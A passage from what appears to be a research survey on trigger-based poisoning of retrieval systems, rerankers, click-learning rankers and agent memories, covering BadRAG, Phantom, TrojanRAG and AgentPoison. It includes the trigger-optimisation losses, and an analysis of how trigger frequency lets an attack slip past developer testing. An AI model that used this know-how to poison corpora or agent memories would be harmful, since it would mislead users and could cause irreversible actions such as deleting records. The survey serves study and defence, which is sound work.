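The better argument for the narrow use is that the two attacks need different repairs. Replacing the retriever with a clean copy of the same model removes a backdoor in the weights, but a crafted passage would still work. Switching to a different retriever, from Contriever to DPR, would probably disable Phantom's passage. In this respect the passage is closer to an adversarial example, an input designed to fool an unaltered model, except that the attacker stores it in the corpus and someone else's query activates it.

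It is therefore reasonable to say that a poisoned RAG system behaves as if it had a backdoor, but calling its retriever backdoored is misleading. An operator who took that description literally would search the retriever's weights for a change that isn't there instead of searching the corpus for the poisoned document.

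## Which queries set the attack off: rare tokens, ordinary words, topics and errors

Researchers have used triggers ranging from a meaningless pair of letters to any question about diet. The trigger affects who the victims are, how often the attack happens and how likely the operator is to notice it.

### Who supplies the trigger

The attacker can type the trigger, a user can copy it without knowing what it does, or any user can include it by chance. The table gives an example query for each kind.

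| Trigger | What it is | Example query | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | A string that hardly ever occurs in normal text | "cf who wrote Middlemarch?" | The attacker |
| Ordinary word or phrase | Everyday wording | "Can you tell me who wrote Middlemarch?" | A user who copies it, or any user |
| Named entity | The name of a person, company or product | "How much does an Xbox weigh?" | Any user |
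| Topic | A subject, whatever words the user chooses | "Is brown bread better for you than white?" | Any user |
| Error | A kind of mistake | "Who were the first woman in space?" | Any user |

Everyday phrases are the hardest triggers to classify. Cheng and colleagues used openings such as "Can you tell me" and "Please provide the answer", and expected people who adopted them to become unwitting accomplices or victims. An attacker could spread such a phrase in a list of recommended prompts, and a developer who copied it into an application's query template would trigger the backdoor on every question. But many people write "Can you tell me" without copying it from anywhere.

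### The objection that attackers can't edit queries

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *MIRAGE* that trigger-based attacks on RAG depend on what they call query tampering, in which someone inserts the trigger into the user's query when the user asks it. They consider this "rarely feasible" in realistic, open-domain settings, and list AgentPoison, BadRAG and TrojanRAG as attacks that require it.

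The objection is convincing when the attacker uses rare tokens to target other people. Nobody types "cf" before a question by accident, and an attacker who could edit other people's queries would have easier ways to mislead them. The same applies to AgentPoison's optimised triggers.

Rare tokens still work when the attacker is also the user, because the attacker can type the trigger directly. In *RAGLeak*, the attacker types an emoji to make the language model reveal private documents. Clop and Teglia study only accidental triggers because they think an attacker has little interest in producing a chosen output from their own query. That reasoning holds for adverts and false answers, but an attacker does benefit from using their own query to steal documents. Clop and Teglia suggest that future work study attackers who deliberately trigger systems that can take actions.

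The objection does not apply to names, topics and errors, since users type them unprompted. It is odd that Chen and colleagues include BadRAG in their list, because its keywords for Donald Trump are words that people type anyway. They also include TrojanRAG, although its experiments covered everyday phrases as well as rare strings. They leave out Phantom and the grammar-error attack, which are the most direct counterexamples to the objection. Chaudhari and colleagues tested Phantom on real user queries that already contained the trigger. Long and colleagues chose grammatical errors because a trigger that only the attacker controls limits how far the attack can spread.

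A weaker version of the objection does apply to natural triggers, because the attacker has to predict what users will ask about. Chen and colleagues also list this as a requirement of all three attacks. It is harder to predict the words that staff type into a company's internal search tool than to predict that people will ask about Netflix. The attack in *MIRAGE* itself uses no trigger. It starts from a genuine document, has a language model simulate the questions that different readers might ask about it, and writes a falsified version to match those questions. The attacker still has to guess users' queries, but guessing them for one document is easier.

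### Common triggers reach more people but are easier to notice

If a system receives $N$ queries a day, a share $f$ of them contains the trigger, and the attack succeeds on a share $a$ of those, then the attacker can expect $Nfa$ successes a day. A larger $f$ means more victims, but it also makes the trigger more likely to turn up when the developer tests the system. A test with $n$ randomly chosen user queries includes at least one triggered query with probability

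$$1-(1-f)^n$$

The table shows the effect for a system with 10,000 queries a day and a test of 500 queries. The last column assumes that every triggered query gets a wrong answer.

| Share of queries with the trigger | Triggered queries a day | Chance that the test includes one | Largest expected fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 5% | 0.01 points |
| 0.5% | 50 | 92% | 0.5 points |
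| 5% | 500 | Over 99.9% | 5 points |

A test can include triggered queries without revealing the attack. If a clean system answers 80% of questions correctly, chance alone moves its score on 500 questions by about 1.8 points (one standard error). A half-point fall would be too small to distinguish from chance, so the developer would have to read individual answers to find the attack. A five-point fall is nearly three standard errors and would probably attract attention. An attacker who switches from a trigger found in 0.01% of queries to one found in 0.5% therefore reaches 50 times as many victims, and the average score is still unlikely to reveal the attack.

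Very rare triggers have a less obvious drawback, because planted passages sometimes turn up for clean queries too. In the BadRAG experiments on Contriever, the lowest rate at which this happened was 0.12% at top-10, or about 12 of every 10,000 clean queries. Suppose a system receives 10,000 clean queries a day. If only one other query contained the trigger, planted passages would turn up for about 12 clean queries and at most one triggered query. With 50 triggered queries a day and a perfect attack, about four in five of the affected queries would contain the trigger. The BadRAG corpus was small, and in a larger one the planted passages would probably appear less often for clean queries. Even so, an attacker who picks a rare trigger needs a very selective passage to stay hidden.

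How often a trigger appears in queries depends on the system as well as the word. "Alzheimer's" is uncommon in queries to a general search engine but common in those at a neurology clinic, so the same planted document could go unnoticed on the first system and cause obvious trouble on the second.

Grammatical errors may be too common to make a discreet trigger. Long and colleagues warn that a very frequent trigger would expose the attack, but they also cite estimates of 13.5 mistakes per 100 words in emails and 39 in social media posts. If mistakes occurred independently at the email rate, the share of seven-word queries with at least one would be

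$$1-(1-0.135)^7 \approx 64\%$$

Even at the error rate in the student essays, where about 6% of words were wrong, the share would be 35%. Both shares are far above the highest frequency in the table. The estimates for emails and posts may include spelling or punctuation errors that don't trigger the backdoor, and people write search queries differently from emails. But if the true share is close to either estimate, the attack stays hidden only when developers test on questions with fewer errors than their users make.

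### Rare strings and everyday phrases

Success rates are more useful for comparing triggers within a study than across studies. The studies use different retrievers and corpora, and some measure retrieval while others measure the final answer. None of them tested all five kinds of trigger on the same retriever, so their results don't show which kind works best.

Cheng and colleagues compared rare strings with everyday phrases as triggers. The table gives the share of triggered queries that got the attacker's answer, averaged over the four language models in their main results.

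| Dataset | Rare strings | Everyday phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| WebQuestions | 74.6% | 85.8% |
| HotpotQA | 75.6% | 63.7% |
| MS MARCO | 76.2% | 75.5% |
| Film reviews | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| News articles | 84.1% | 74.9% |

Over the four question datasets, the averages are almost identical, at 77.8% for rare strings and 77.9% for phrases. An attacker who trains the retriever therefore seems to lose little by choosing a trigger that innocent users might type. The comparison wasn't quite even, since the researchers inserted each rare string three times but each phrase only once. A phrase of several words may affect the encoder about as much as a short string repeated three times.

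The differences on single datasets are harder to interpret. The phrases did worse on HotpotQA with all four language models, which suggests a real weakness there. Their advantage on WebQuestions is less certain because that test probably used only about 30 questions, since every success rate for phrases is a multiple of one thirtieth.

Neither kind of trigger changed average answer accuracy on clean questions by more than three points on any of the four datasets. The phrases were about as effective as the rare strings at making language models comply with harmful requests. GPT-4 rated 24% to 90% of the responses as harmful when the trigger was a phrase, compared with 29% to 92% when it was a rare string.

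The backdoor may also activate more often than the attacker intended. Cheng and colleagues found that some triggers absent from the training data also worked. If a backdoor trained on "Can you tell me" also responds to "Could you tell me", counting the exact phrase in a sample of queries underestimates $f$.

The exact choice of rare trigger seems to matter little once training has linked it to the behaviour. *RAGLeak* tested three emojis on three small language models. On healthcare documents, success rates ranged from 90% to 100% across all combinations. On the Enron emails, changing the emoji changed any one model's success rate by at most five percentage points. This backdoor was in the language model, so the result doesn't directly show that the same holds for retrievers.

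### Some errors work much better than others

Long and colleagues also backdoored their retriever with one type of error at a time, keeping the error rate the same. The table gives the share of triggered queries that retrieved a planted passage.

| Type of error | Top 5 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Verb form | 20.37% | 29.28% |
| Replacement by a synonym | 20.18% | 32.09% |
| Article or determiner | 13.19% | 24.21% |
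| Singular or plural noun | 8.96% | 20.62% |
| Preposition | 2.22% | 7.38% |

The best error type did nine times as well as the worst at top-5. Long and colleagues don't explain the gap. The poor result with prepositions probably isn't due to encoders paying little attention to small words, since articles are just as small and did about six times as well.

Long and colleagues took the synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning, so many of the altered queries would have been correct English with a less usual word. This suggests that an unusual choice of words can trigger the attack even when the query contains no mistake.

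Verb forms and synonyms alone did better at top-5 than the mixture of all 27 error types. On WebQuestions, the mixture reached 12.50% in the full corpus and 6.59% in a reduced one, and the paper doesn't make clear which corpus the test of single types used. Even at 12.50%, against 20.37% for verb forms, the mixture would affect more users if its errors occurred in more than 1.6 times as many queries, which is likely with 27 types of error.

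Long and colleagues also found that removing the less frequent substitutions from the mixture made the attack much weaker. This seems to conflict with the good results for single error types. The attack may have weakened because the procedure can alter fewer words with a smaller table of substitutions, so some texts end up with fewer errors. The attack was only slightly less successful with errors from a different source, described as mistakes by native English speakers, so the trigger doesn't depend on the habits of English learners.

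Error triggers are fragile if a system rewrites queries before searching. When ChatGPT paraphrased the triggered queries, the share that retrieved a planted passage in the top five fell from 6.59% to 0.10%, slightly below the 0.15% for clean queries. Long and colleagues discuss paraphrasing as a defence that developers would have to set up in advance, but a system that rephrases queries for other reasons would get the same protection. Paraphrasing might also remove a fixed opening phrase. It would do much less against names and topics, because a good paraphrase keeps the question's subject.

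### Narrow topics, broad topics and groups of words

With a clean retriever, a narrow topic such as Alzheimer's disease is much easier to attack than a broad one such as nutrition, but Clop and Teglia's backdoor worked about equally well on both. Broad topics are therefore practical triggers mainly for attackers who can influence the retriever's training.

Topic triggers may also make the language model more likely to follow a planted instruction. In a separate test on general questions, Clop and Teglia found that Vicuna did so in at most 27% of cases, whatever the instruction's wording and position. When a backdoored retriever delivered the advert for a food delivery service in answer to nutrition questions, Vicuna followed the advert's instruction in 71% of cases on NFCorpus and 88% on HotpotQA, with ten retrieved documents. Clop and Teglia think the rate was higher because the advert suited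 the subject of the question. They expect grammatical errors to help less with this, since a query with a mistake can be about anything.

This explanation is plausible but not well established. The 27% figure is an average over three aims. One was to make the model ignore the question altogether, which may be harder than adding an advert. In the Alzheimer's version, the link also suited the subject, but Vicuna often left it out.

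An attacker who can't train the retriever can approximate a topic with a list of words. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how BadRAG does this for politics, with a group for "Republican" that includes "Governor", "Red States" and "Pro-Life". A list can match more queries than a single word, up to the sum of the words' separate shares. Forty words that each occur in 0.01% of queries could together cover up to 0.4%.

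A list of words only approximates the topic. "Governor" also occurs in questions about Democratic governors, so the attack would affect some queries unrelated to Republicans. It would also miss a question about Republican tax policy that used none of the listed words. A success rate measured only on queries with the listed words doesn't reveal either problem.

### Predicting which words will work on a clean retriever

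When the attacker can't change the encoder, some words don't work as triggers at all. Chaudhari and colleagues describe what a trigger needs in order to work. Let $s_k(q)$ be the score of the lowest-ranked passage that still makes the top-k for query $q$. The attacker needs a passage vector $v$ such that

$$E_q(q_t)\cdot v > s_k(q_t) \quad\text{and}\quad E_q(q_c)\cdot v < s_k(q_c)$$

for every triggered query $q_t$ and every clean query $q_c$. If the cut-off score were the same for all queries, this would mean that a flat boundary could separate the vectors of triggered queries from those of clean ones.

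An initial test for a boundary between queries with and without a trigger used 50 of each for every trigger. A linear classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly for nearly every trigger, but this is weak evidence of a meaningful boundary. When vectors have 768 entries, as in Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, a flat boundary can almost always separate 100 of them, even if they are divided into groups at random.

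Chaudhari and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the average vector of the triggered queries and the average vector of the clean ones. If $\delta$ is the difference between these averages, the attacker's passage scores higher on triggered queries than on clean ones by an average of

$$v\cdot\delta \le \lVert v\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. For a passage vector of a given length, the distance $\lVert\delta\rVert$ therefore limits how well the passage can tell the two groups apart. It doesn't take into account how strong the competing passages are, so it can't predict success exactly.

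Of 198 triggers tested from the vocabulary of MS MARCO queries, only about half were viable, even by the low standard that the attack succeed more than once. The distance predicted viability reasonably well, especially when it was very large or very small.

Phantom's high success rates with brands and celebrities are therefore not typical of words in general, though an ordinary word can also work well as a trigger. On HotpotQA, the planted passage reached the top five for 89.3% to 96.5% of queries with the word "basketball" and 92.0% to 96.0% of those with "Disney".

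An attacker can check the distance before crafting a passage, using only the query encoder and some sample queries. This helps if any of several words would serve as the trigger. An attacker who wants to damage a particular company or person can't choose a different name, and the same name can work well on one retriever and badly on another. "LeBron James", for example, was the most successful of three triggers against the fine-tuned Contriever and the least successful against DPR.

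## Backdoors and false clicks in ranking models

The triggers described so far act on the retriever. Many systems also use a reranker, and shops and search engines have their own ranking models. An attacker can corrupt a ranking model's weights, write a document that an uncorrupted model ranks too high, or send false clicks to a model that learns from user clicks. All three can raise the attacker's item in the ranking, but each needs a different fix.

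| Attack | What the attacker changes | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored ranker | The ranker's weights | Replacing the model with a clean copy |
| Altered document | The text of a document | Deleting the document |
| False clicks | The record of what users clicked | Discarding the false clicks and relearning the ranking |

### What a reranker can react to

Unlike a dense retriever, a reranker processes the query and the passage together. *Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes a common design in which a model such as BERT receives the two joined into one text, and a final layer turns its output into a single score. Each word of the query can then change how the model processes each word of the passage, so the trigger can be in the query, the passage or a combination of the two.

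A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so a trigger in the query that raised every passage's score by the same amount would not change it. A backdoor that reacts to the query alone has to change passages' scores by different amounts, for example by reversing the order so that the least relevant passages on the shortlist come first. If the backdoor reacts to the passage alone, it can simply raise the score of any passage with the attacker's mark.

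A dense retriever can learn to respond to a trigger that appears in both the query and the passage, as Long and colleagues showed with grammatical errors. But its score adds the contributions of the meaning and the trigger, so a strong trigger can raise a passage on the wrong subject. A reranker could learn to count the trigger only in passages that also address the question, which would make the attack harder to notice.

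A backdoored reranker is weaker in another respect, because it can only reorder the retriever's shortlist. If the retriever is clean, the attacker's passage has to be close enough to the query's subject to get onto that list. So even a backdoor triggered by the passage alone affects only some queries in practice.

### Backdoors trained into rankers

Researchers have published much less on backdoored rerankers than on backdoored retrievers. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) mainly study language models that grade other models' answers, but they include a short case study of a reranker. They added one meaningless token to 10% of 200,000 passages from MS MARCO and trained a BERT reranker on the result. On 6,980 test queries, the reranker put the poisoned passage first 96.9% of the time, versus 0.7% in the clean comparison.

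The backdoor made ordinary ranking somewhat worse. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the correct passage, was 0.205 for the poisoned reranker and 0.226 for the clean one. This 9% drop was probably measured on lists without the planted passage, since a planted passage in first place would push every correct one down and lower the score much more.

The trigger in this test was in the passage, so the effect wasn't tied to chosen queries. An experiment by Tong and colleagues gives some indication of what a trigger elsewhere could do. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to grade answers from 1 to 5 and put the trigger in different parts of its input. The model gave the top grade in 93.75% of cases when the trigger was in the answer, 67.5% when it was in the grading rubric, and 60% when it was in the instruction. Without the backdoor, the rate was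 zero. A model can evidently learn a trigger outside the text it is judging, and the instruction plays roughly the role of a reranker's query. However, the 60% doesn't carry over directly to reranking, because a higher grade for every answer would not change the ranking.

The attack worked much better when the attacker had more control over the training data. When the attacker could only add the token to examples that already had the top grade, the backdoored grader gave the top grade in 1.25% of cases. Also changing the grades of randomly chosen examples raised this to 25%, and choosing which examples to poison raised it to 93.8%. If rerankers behave similarly, the main danger is a checkpoint the attacker trained rather than a few poisoned web pages in someone else's training set.

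*Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) describes a similar backdoor in a recommender built on a language model. The attacker creates fake users whose recorded choice is always an item with the trigger in its title, whatever they chose before. The model learns to recommend any item whose title contains the trigger, regardless of the real user's tastes. The trigger is again part of the item, so neither the reranker nor the recommender experiments test the case closest to a backdoored retriever, in which a word in the query activates the attack.

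### Documents that fool an honest ranker

An attacker who can't modify the ranker can still alter a document. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, replace important words with synonyms until the document ranks higher. *Order-Disorder* adds a short string, which it calls a trigger even though the ranker was never trained to respond to it. This string moved nearly 40% of passages from around 1,000th place into the top 100. Both methods use the target's rankings to build a substitute model, so they don't need its weights. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, fine-tuned a language model to write such additions, which worked on rerankers, embedding models and rankers based on language models.

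Rankers can have weaknesses that resemble backdoors even when nobody has poisoned them. Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, found a handful of words, including "tornadoes" and "earthquakes", that moved irrelevant documents up the rankings for queries on many subjects. Such a word works much like the trigger token in the *BadJudge* reranker.

### When a clean reranker undoes a retriever's choice

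A clean reranker placed after a backdoored retriever scores the shortlist independently, so it should move any irrelevant documents the retriever promoted back down. For example, the article about Pavia Cathedral in the experiments by Xu and colleagues answered hardly any of the questions it was retrieved for, and the document in Clop and Teglia's attack contained only instructions.

The reranker can only help if enough honest passages are on the shortlist. Suppose the retriever returns $n$ passages, of which $b$ are the attacker's choices, and the reranker keeps $m$. At least

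$$\max\big(0,\; m-(n-b)\big)$$

of the attacker's choices then reach the language model, however good the reranker is. With ten passages retrieved and five kept, six bad passages guarantee that one gets through. With 50 retrieved, it takes 46. A longer shortlist therefore protects against an attacker with few passages. It doesn't help if the backdoor has pushed the right passage out of the shortlist altogether.

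A reranker also scores passages for relevance, not truth. Cheng and colleagues planted passages that address the question but answer it falsely, and a clean reranker is unlikely to reject them.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, provide indirect evidence for both points. They tested how reranking affects crafted passages, but only with clean retrievers, so the results may not hold for a backdoored one. With retrieval alone, three earlier attacks, including Zou and colleagues', made the language model give the attacker's answer for 84% to 96% of target questions. When the system also split documents into chunks and reranked them, the rates fell to between 12% and 37%.

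The result can't be attributed to the reranker alone, because the researchers added chunking at the same time. Chunking can separate the text that gets a document retrieved from the text that misleads the language model. With chunks of 128 characters, the best chunk from the attack by Zou and colleagues typically kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the query.

Nie and colleagues then designed passages for the full system. Each section of a passage makes sense by itself and answers the question, and the optimisation rewards high scores from both the retriever and a substitute reranker. This attack succeeded on 89% to 96% of questions despite chunking and reranking. In one test with GPT-4o, the success rate was 92.2% with the full method, 55.8% without the reranker's score, and 14.2% when the attacker optimised for retrieval alone.

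A reranker is therefore a useful barrier against attackers who don't account for it. An attacker with a backdoored retriever may get past it more easily, because the backdoor already ensures retrieval and the attacker can write the whole text to score highly with the reranker.

### How false clicks change a ranking

Some rankers keep learning after release, with clicks as evidence of what users want. Researchers call this online learning to rank. Each round has four steps:

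1. The ranker chooses $K$ items from a pool of $L$ and shows them in order.
2. The user clicks on something or leaves.
3. The ranker counts a click as evidence for an item, and counts a missing click against an item that the user probably saw.
4. It updates its estimates and uses them for the next list.

Step 3 needs a click model, which is an assumption about how people read a list. In the position-based model, the probability of a click on item $a$ in position $k$ is $\chi(k)\,\alpha(a)$, where $\chi(k)$ is the chance that the user looks at that position and $\alpha(a)$ is the item's attractiveness. In the cascade model, the user reads from the top and stops at the first attractive item, so the click gives the ranker no information about the items below it.

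Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users*, illustrate the danger of fake users with an example of two products. Product one is better, but customers look only at the top-ranked product. If early fake visitors make product one look worse than it is, the ranker moves it down. Real customers then never see it, so the ranker gets no evidence to correct the mistake.

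Many rankers try to avoid this trap by giving rarely seen items a bonus. They rank each item by an upper confidence bound (UCB), such as

$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{1.5\,\ln t}{N_a}}$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the item's observed click rate, $N_a$ the number of times users have seen it and $t$ the number of visitors so far. The bonus grows as $t$ rises, but very slowly. Suppose product one has 240 recorded views and no clicks because of the fake visitors, while 30% of real customers click on product two. Even at the millionth visitor, product one's bonus is only 0.294. The ranker keeps it below product two the whole time, although its true click rate is higher.

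### How many false clicks are enough

The published bounds depend on what the attacker controls. In the table, $T$ is the total number of rounds, and "of the order of" leaves out constants that depend on the items.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Amount that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Golrezaei and colleagues | Fake visitors | Of the order of $\log^2 T$ visitors |
| Zuo and colleagues | Every click record | Of the order of $\log T$ changed clicks |
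| Wang and colleagues, on the BatchRank algorithm | Every click record in an opening period | $16L\log T$ rounds, with at most $K$ changes in each |

Golrezaei and colleagues proved that fake visitors can make a UCB ranker lose clicks in proportion to the total number of visitors, $T$, and never recover, even if the number of fake visitors grows only as $\log^2 T$. When $T$ grows from a million to a billion, $\log^2 T$ only slightly more than doubles. Of the three settings, this is the closest to a click farm, a business that sells fake visits. Golrezaei and colleagues cite a report that some Amazon sellers pay $10,000 a month for help reaching the top positions.

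*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who can see and change each click before it reaches the ranker. Its attacks keep a chosen item on the list in all but about $\log T$ of $T$ rounds. They work on UCB rankers under both the position-based and cascade click models, and a version that changes more clicks works on any ranker that would make at most about $\log T$ mistakes on its own. In the position-based model, the bound on rounds without the item also grows with the inverse square of the probability that users look at the last position.

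The attacker has to protect other items besides the target, because the ranker must fill the whole list. In a test with film ratings where the ranker showed 10 of 100 films, removing clicks from every film except the target failed. The attack by Zuo and colleagues protected nine other films and changed 40% fewer clicks than a cruder method that also protected nine.

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who manipulates feedback only during an opening period, reporting a click on the target whenever it appears and no clicks on anything else. BatchRank, the ranker in the table, permanently separates better items from worse ones once it has enough evidence, so the target stays in first place after the attacker leaves. With 50 items, five of them shown each round, and a million rounds, the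 opening period lasts about 11,000 rounds, or about 1% of the total, and needs at most 55,000 changes to the feedback. The attacker must control all the feedback during this period, which a click farm could do only on a new system with few real visitors.

Wang and colleagues also consider an attacker who changes the list that the user sees rather than the clicks, perhaps through a malicious browser extension. The extension replaces competing items with unappealing ones that nobody clicks on, and the ranker counts the lack of clicks against the items that were replaced.

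These are all upper bounds on how much an attacker needs to change. Zuo and colleagues note that no lower bound was known, so a cleverer attacker might need fewer changes.

### Rankers that tolerate false clicks

Better algorithms can limit the damage. Golrezaei and colleagues designed one that widens its margins of error to allow for a known number $F$ of fake visitors. It loses on the order of $\log T + F$ clicks compared with the best ranking. When $F$ is unknown, a second algorithm loses on the order of $F\log T$ clicks. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also gives algorithms for known and unknown amounts of click fraud.

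Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, improve on this for the cascade model. Their algorithm divides an item's click record into blocks, takes the median of each block and averages the medians, with a correction for the bias that this introduces. A few false clicks rarely change a block's median. With $C$ as the total amount of corruption and $\Delta$ as the smallest gap in click rate between an item that belongs on the list and one that doesn't, the loss is of the order of

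$$LC + \frac{L\log T}{\Delta}$$

The false clicks add a fixed loss that doesn't grow with $T$, whereas in the two-product example the loss continues for as long as the system runs. In experiments over 40,000 rounds, the algorithm lost 97.35% fewer clicks than a standard UCB ranker and 91.60% fewer than the method of Xie and colleagues. Any ranker that learns quickly from genuine clicks must have a loss proportional to $C$.

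### When several organisations train one ranker

Hospitals may want to train a ranker together without sharing their patients' records. In federated online learning to rank, each participant trains a copy on its own users' clicks and sends only the updated weights to a server. The server averages the weights and returns the result to everyone, so one dishonest participant affects all the others.

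Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, simulated ten participants training a shared ranker. The dishonest ones clicked on irrelevant documents and ignored relevant ones. In these experiments, two dishonest participants were enough to make the ranker significantly worse when honest users' clicks were noisy. More than two were needed when honest users clicked on exactly the relevant documents.

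Changing the weights directly could do more harm than false clicks, even when the server used defences. One defence, Krum, keeps only the update closest to the others. It helped against false clicks in most tests with at least two dishonest participants, but it made the ranker worse when nobody was attacking. An operator who can't tell whether an attack is under way therefore has to accept worse rankings when there is no attack in order to keep Krum's protection.

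### Chosen queries or every query

The algorithms behind the bounds learn a single ranking, and their formulas don't include the query. A search engine that used them would keep separate click records for each query. An attacker could then choose which query to corrupt by typing it and clicking on the target. The attack would use no trigger and would affect only the queries chosen this way.

In Wang and Zuccon's simulations, by contrast, one set of weights ranks documents for all queries. False clicks on any query change those weights, so the harm extends to other queries. Wang and Zuccon describe targeted attacks as backdoors but test only untargeted ones.

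An attacker could try to turn false clicks into a backdoor by clicking on a planted passage only when the query contains a chosen word. If the operator later trained a neural reranker on the click log, these clicks would become false training pairs like those that backdoor a retriever. The click studies don't test this attack, and its success would depend on the ranker's input. A reranker that receives the full query could learn to link the word to the passage. The rankers in the federated simulations received only 46 to 700 numbers describing each query-document pair, which might not show whether the query contained the word.

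## Triggered attacks on agents that search and remember

The attacks described so far affect a ranking or a single answer. An agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as stopping a car or deleting a patient's record. It may search several times during a task and keep notes that it retrieves weeks later. A passage from a poisoned retriever or memory can therefore cause an irreversible action, change what the agent searches for next, or influence tasks that the attacker knew nothing about.

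### Choosing the trigger instead of the passage

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks agents that learn from stored examples. Such an agent keeps a memory of past queries and their solutions. When a new query arrives, the agent retrieves the examples whose queries have the most similar vectors. The language model uses these examples to guide its next action.

The attacker adds a few records to the memory, each pairing an ordinary query, with the trigger added, with a solution that demonstrates the harmful action. In Phantom, the attacker starts with a trigger such as "Netflix" and searches for a passage to match it. In AgentPoison, the planted queries are mostly ordinary text, and the attacker searches for a trigger that puts any query containing it close to them in embedding space.

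Let $t$ be the trigger, $q_1$ to $q_m$ a set of sample queries, and $c_1$ to $c_N$ the centres of clusters of genuine stored queries. The search minimises $L_{uni} + \lambda L_{cpt}$, where

$$L_{uni} = -\frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert E(q_j\oplus t) - c_n\rVert,\qquad L_{cpt} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert E(q_j\oplus t) - \bar e\rVert$$

and $\bar e$ is the average vector of the triggered queries. The uniqueness loss $L_{uni}$ falls as triggered queries move away from the genuine ones. The compactness loss $L_{cpt}$ falls as triggered queries on different subjects move closer together.

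A short calculation shows why the attacker wants both. Suppose that all triggered queries, including the planted ones, lie within a distance $r$ of some point, and that all genuine records lie at least $D$ from it. A new triggered query is then at most $2r$ from every planted record and at least $D-r$ from every genuine one. The planted records are certain to be closer if

$$2r < D - r, \quad\text{or}\quad D > 3r$$

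Compactness makes $r$ small and uniqueness makes $D$ large. A large $D$ also keeps the planted records away from clean queries. The uniqueness loss only approximates this condition because it averages the distances to all the clusters. A trigger could get a low loss by moving queries very far from most clusters while leaving them close to one cluster.

The search also requires that the language model be likely to choose the harmful action after reading the planted examples, and that the triggered query read naturally. The researchers measure naturalness with GPT-2, a small language model. The search changes one token at a time and uses the same kind of gradient estimate as HotFlip.

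Both losses contribute to the attack. In tests with GPT-3.5 and a retriever trained with a contrastive loss, leaving out the uniqueness loss reduced retrieval success from 80.0% to 57.4% for a driving agent and from 65.5% to 25.5% for a question-answering agent. Leaving out the compactness loss reduced it to 63.0% and 38.6%, respectively.

### Three agents and three measures of success

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that manages health records.

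| Agent | Memory | Planted records | Target action | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 driving experiences | 20 (0.09%) | A sudden stop | The planned path departs too far from the correct one within three seconds |
| Question answering | 10,000 Wikipedia passages | 4 (0.04%) | Reasoning that cites the trigger | A wrong or unhelpful answer |
| Health records | 700 past tasks | 2 (0.29%) | A stated decision to delete a patient's data | A database command that deletes it |

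The planted driving records would be hard to spot because the researchers chose genuine examples in which stopping was the right decision and added only the trigger. Each record is still a correct example of driving, much as every label is true in a clean-label attack on a retriever's training data.

The study measures success at three points. Retrieval succeeds only if every record the agent retrieves is planted, a stricter test than most retrieval studies use. Action success is the share of successful retrievals after which the agent chooses the target action. End-to-end success is the share of all triggered queries that lead to the final effect. The ranges below cover each pairing of two language models (GPT-3.5 and Llama 3) with two types of retriever.

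| Agent | Retrieval | Action, after successful retrieval | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 78.0% to 84.4% | 64.9% to 94.7% | 54.7% to 59.6% |
| Question answering | 58.4% to 66.7% | 21.7% to 73.6% | 58.6% to 72.5% |
| Health records | 96.7% to 100% | 7.7% to 97.9% | 53.7% to 68.9% |
| Average of all tests | 81.2% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

The paper's abstract gives an average success rate above 80% on each agent, with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned. Only the retrieval success rate reaches 80% on average, and for the question-answering agent it averages 64%. The share of poisoned records for the health-records agent was also nearly three times the stated 0.1%. The end-to-end average of about 63% better summarizes what the attack achieved.

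Even the end-to-end figures are hard to interpret. If the final effect always required both successful retrieval and the target action, the end-to-end rate could not exceed the product of their rates. For the health-records agent with Llama 3 and one of the retrievers, that product is 96.7% × 7.7%, or about 7%, but the end-to-end rate was 68.9%. Most of the deletion commands must have arisen another way, perhaps because the agent issued them without first stating the decision.

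For the question-answering agent, ordinary mistakes also count as successful attacks. With no attack, the Llama 3 versions answered 47.5% and 51.0% of the questions correctly. BadChain, an older attack run for comparison, succeeded at retrieval on 1.2% of questions in one test and never produced the target action, yet its end-to-end success rate was 45.1%. If the same scoring applies with and without the attack, AgentPoison raised the share of wrong answers by about 20 to 30 percentage points. The health-records results are better evidence of harm, since an agent should rarely delete a patient's data unprompted.

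### Whether the trigger works on other embedding models

Chen and colleagues found that AgentPoison's triggers generally transferred well between embedding models, especially those with similar training. They made triggers for five models and, for all three agents, tested each trigger on the other four models and on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which they could use only through its public interface. Clop and Teglia therefore misdescribe the paper when they say that AgentPoison needs access to the victim's embedding model because nobody had observed its triggers transfer to other models.

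Clop and Teglia make the remark in their review of earlier work. Their own experiments use only one embedding model, so they provide no evidence against transfer. The attacker needs the weights of some embedding model to optimise a trigger, but that model doesn't have to be the victim's.

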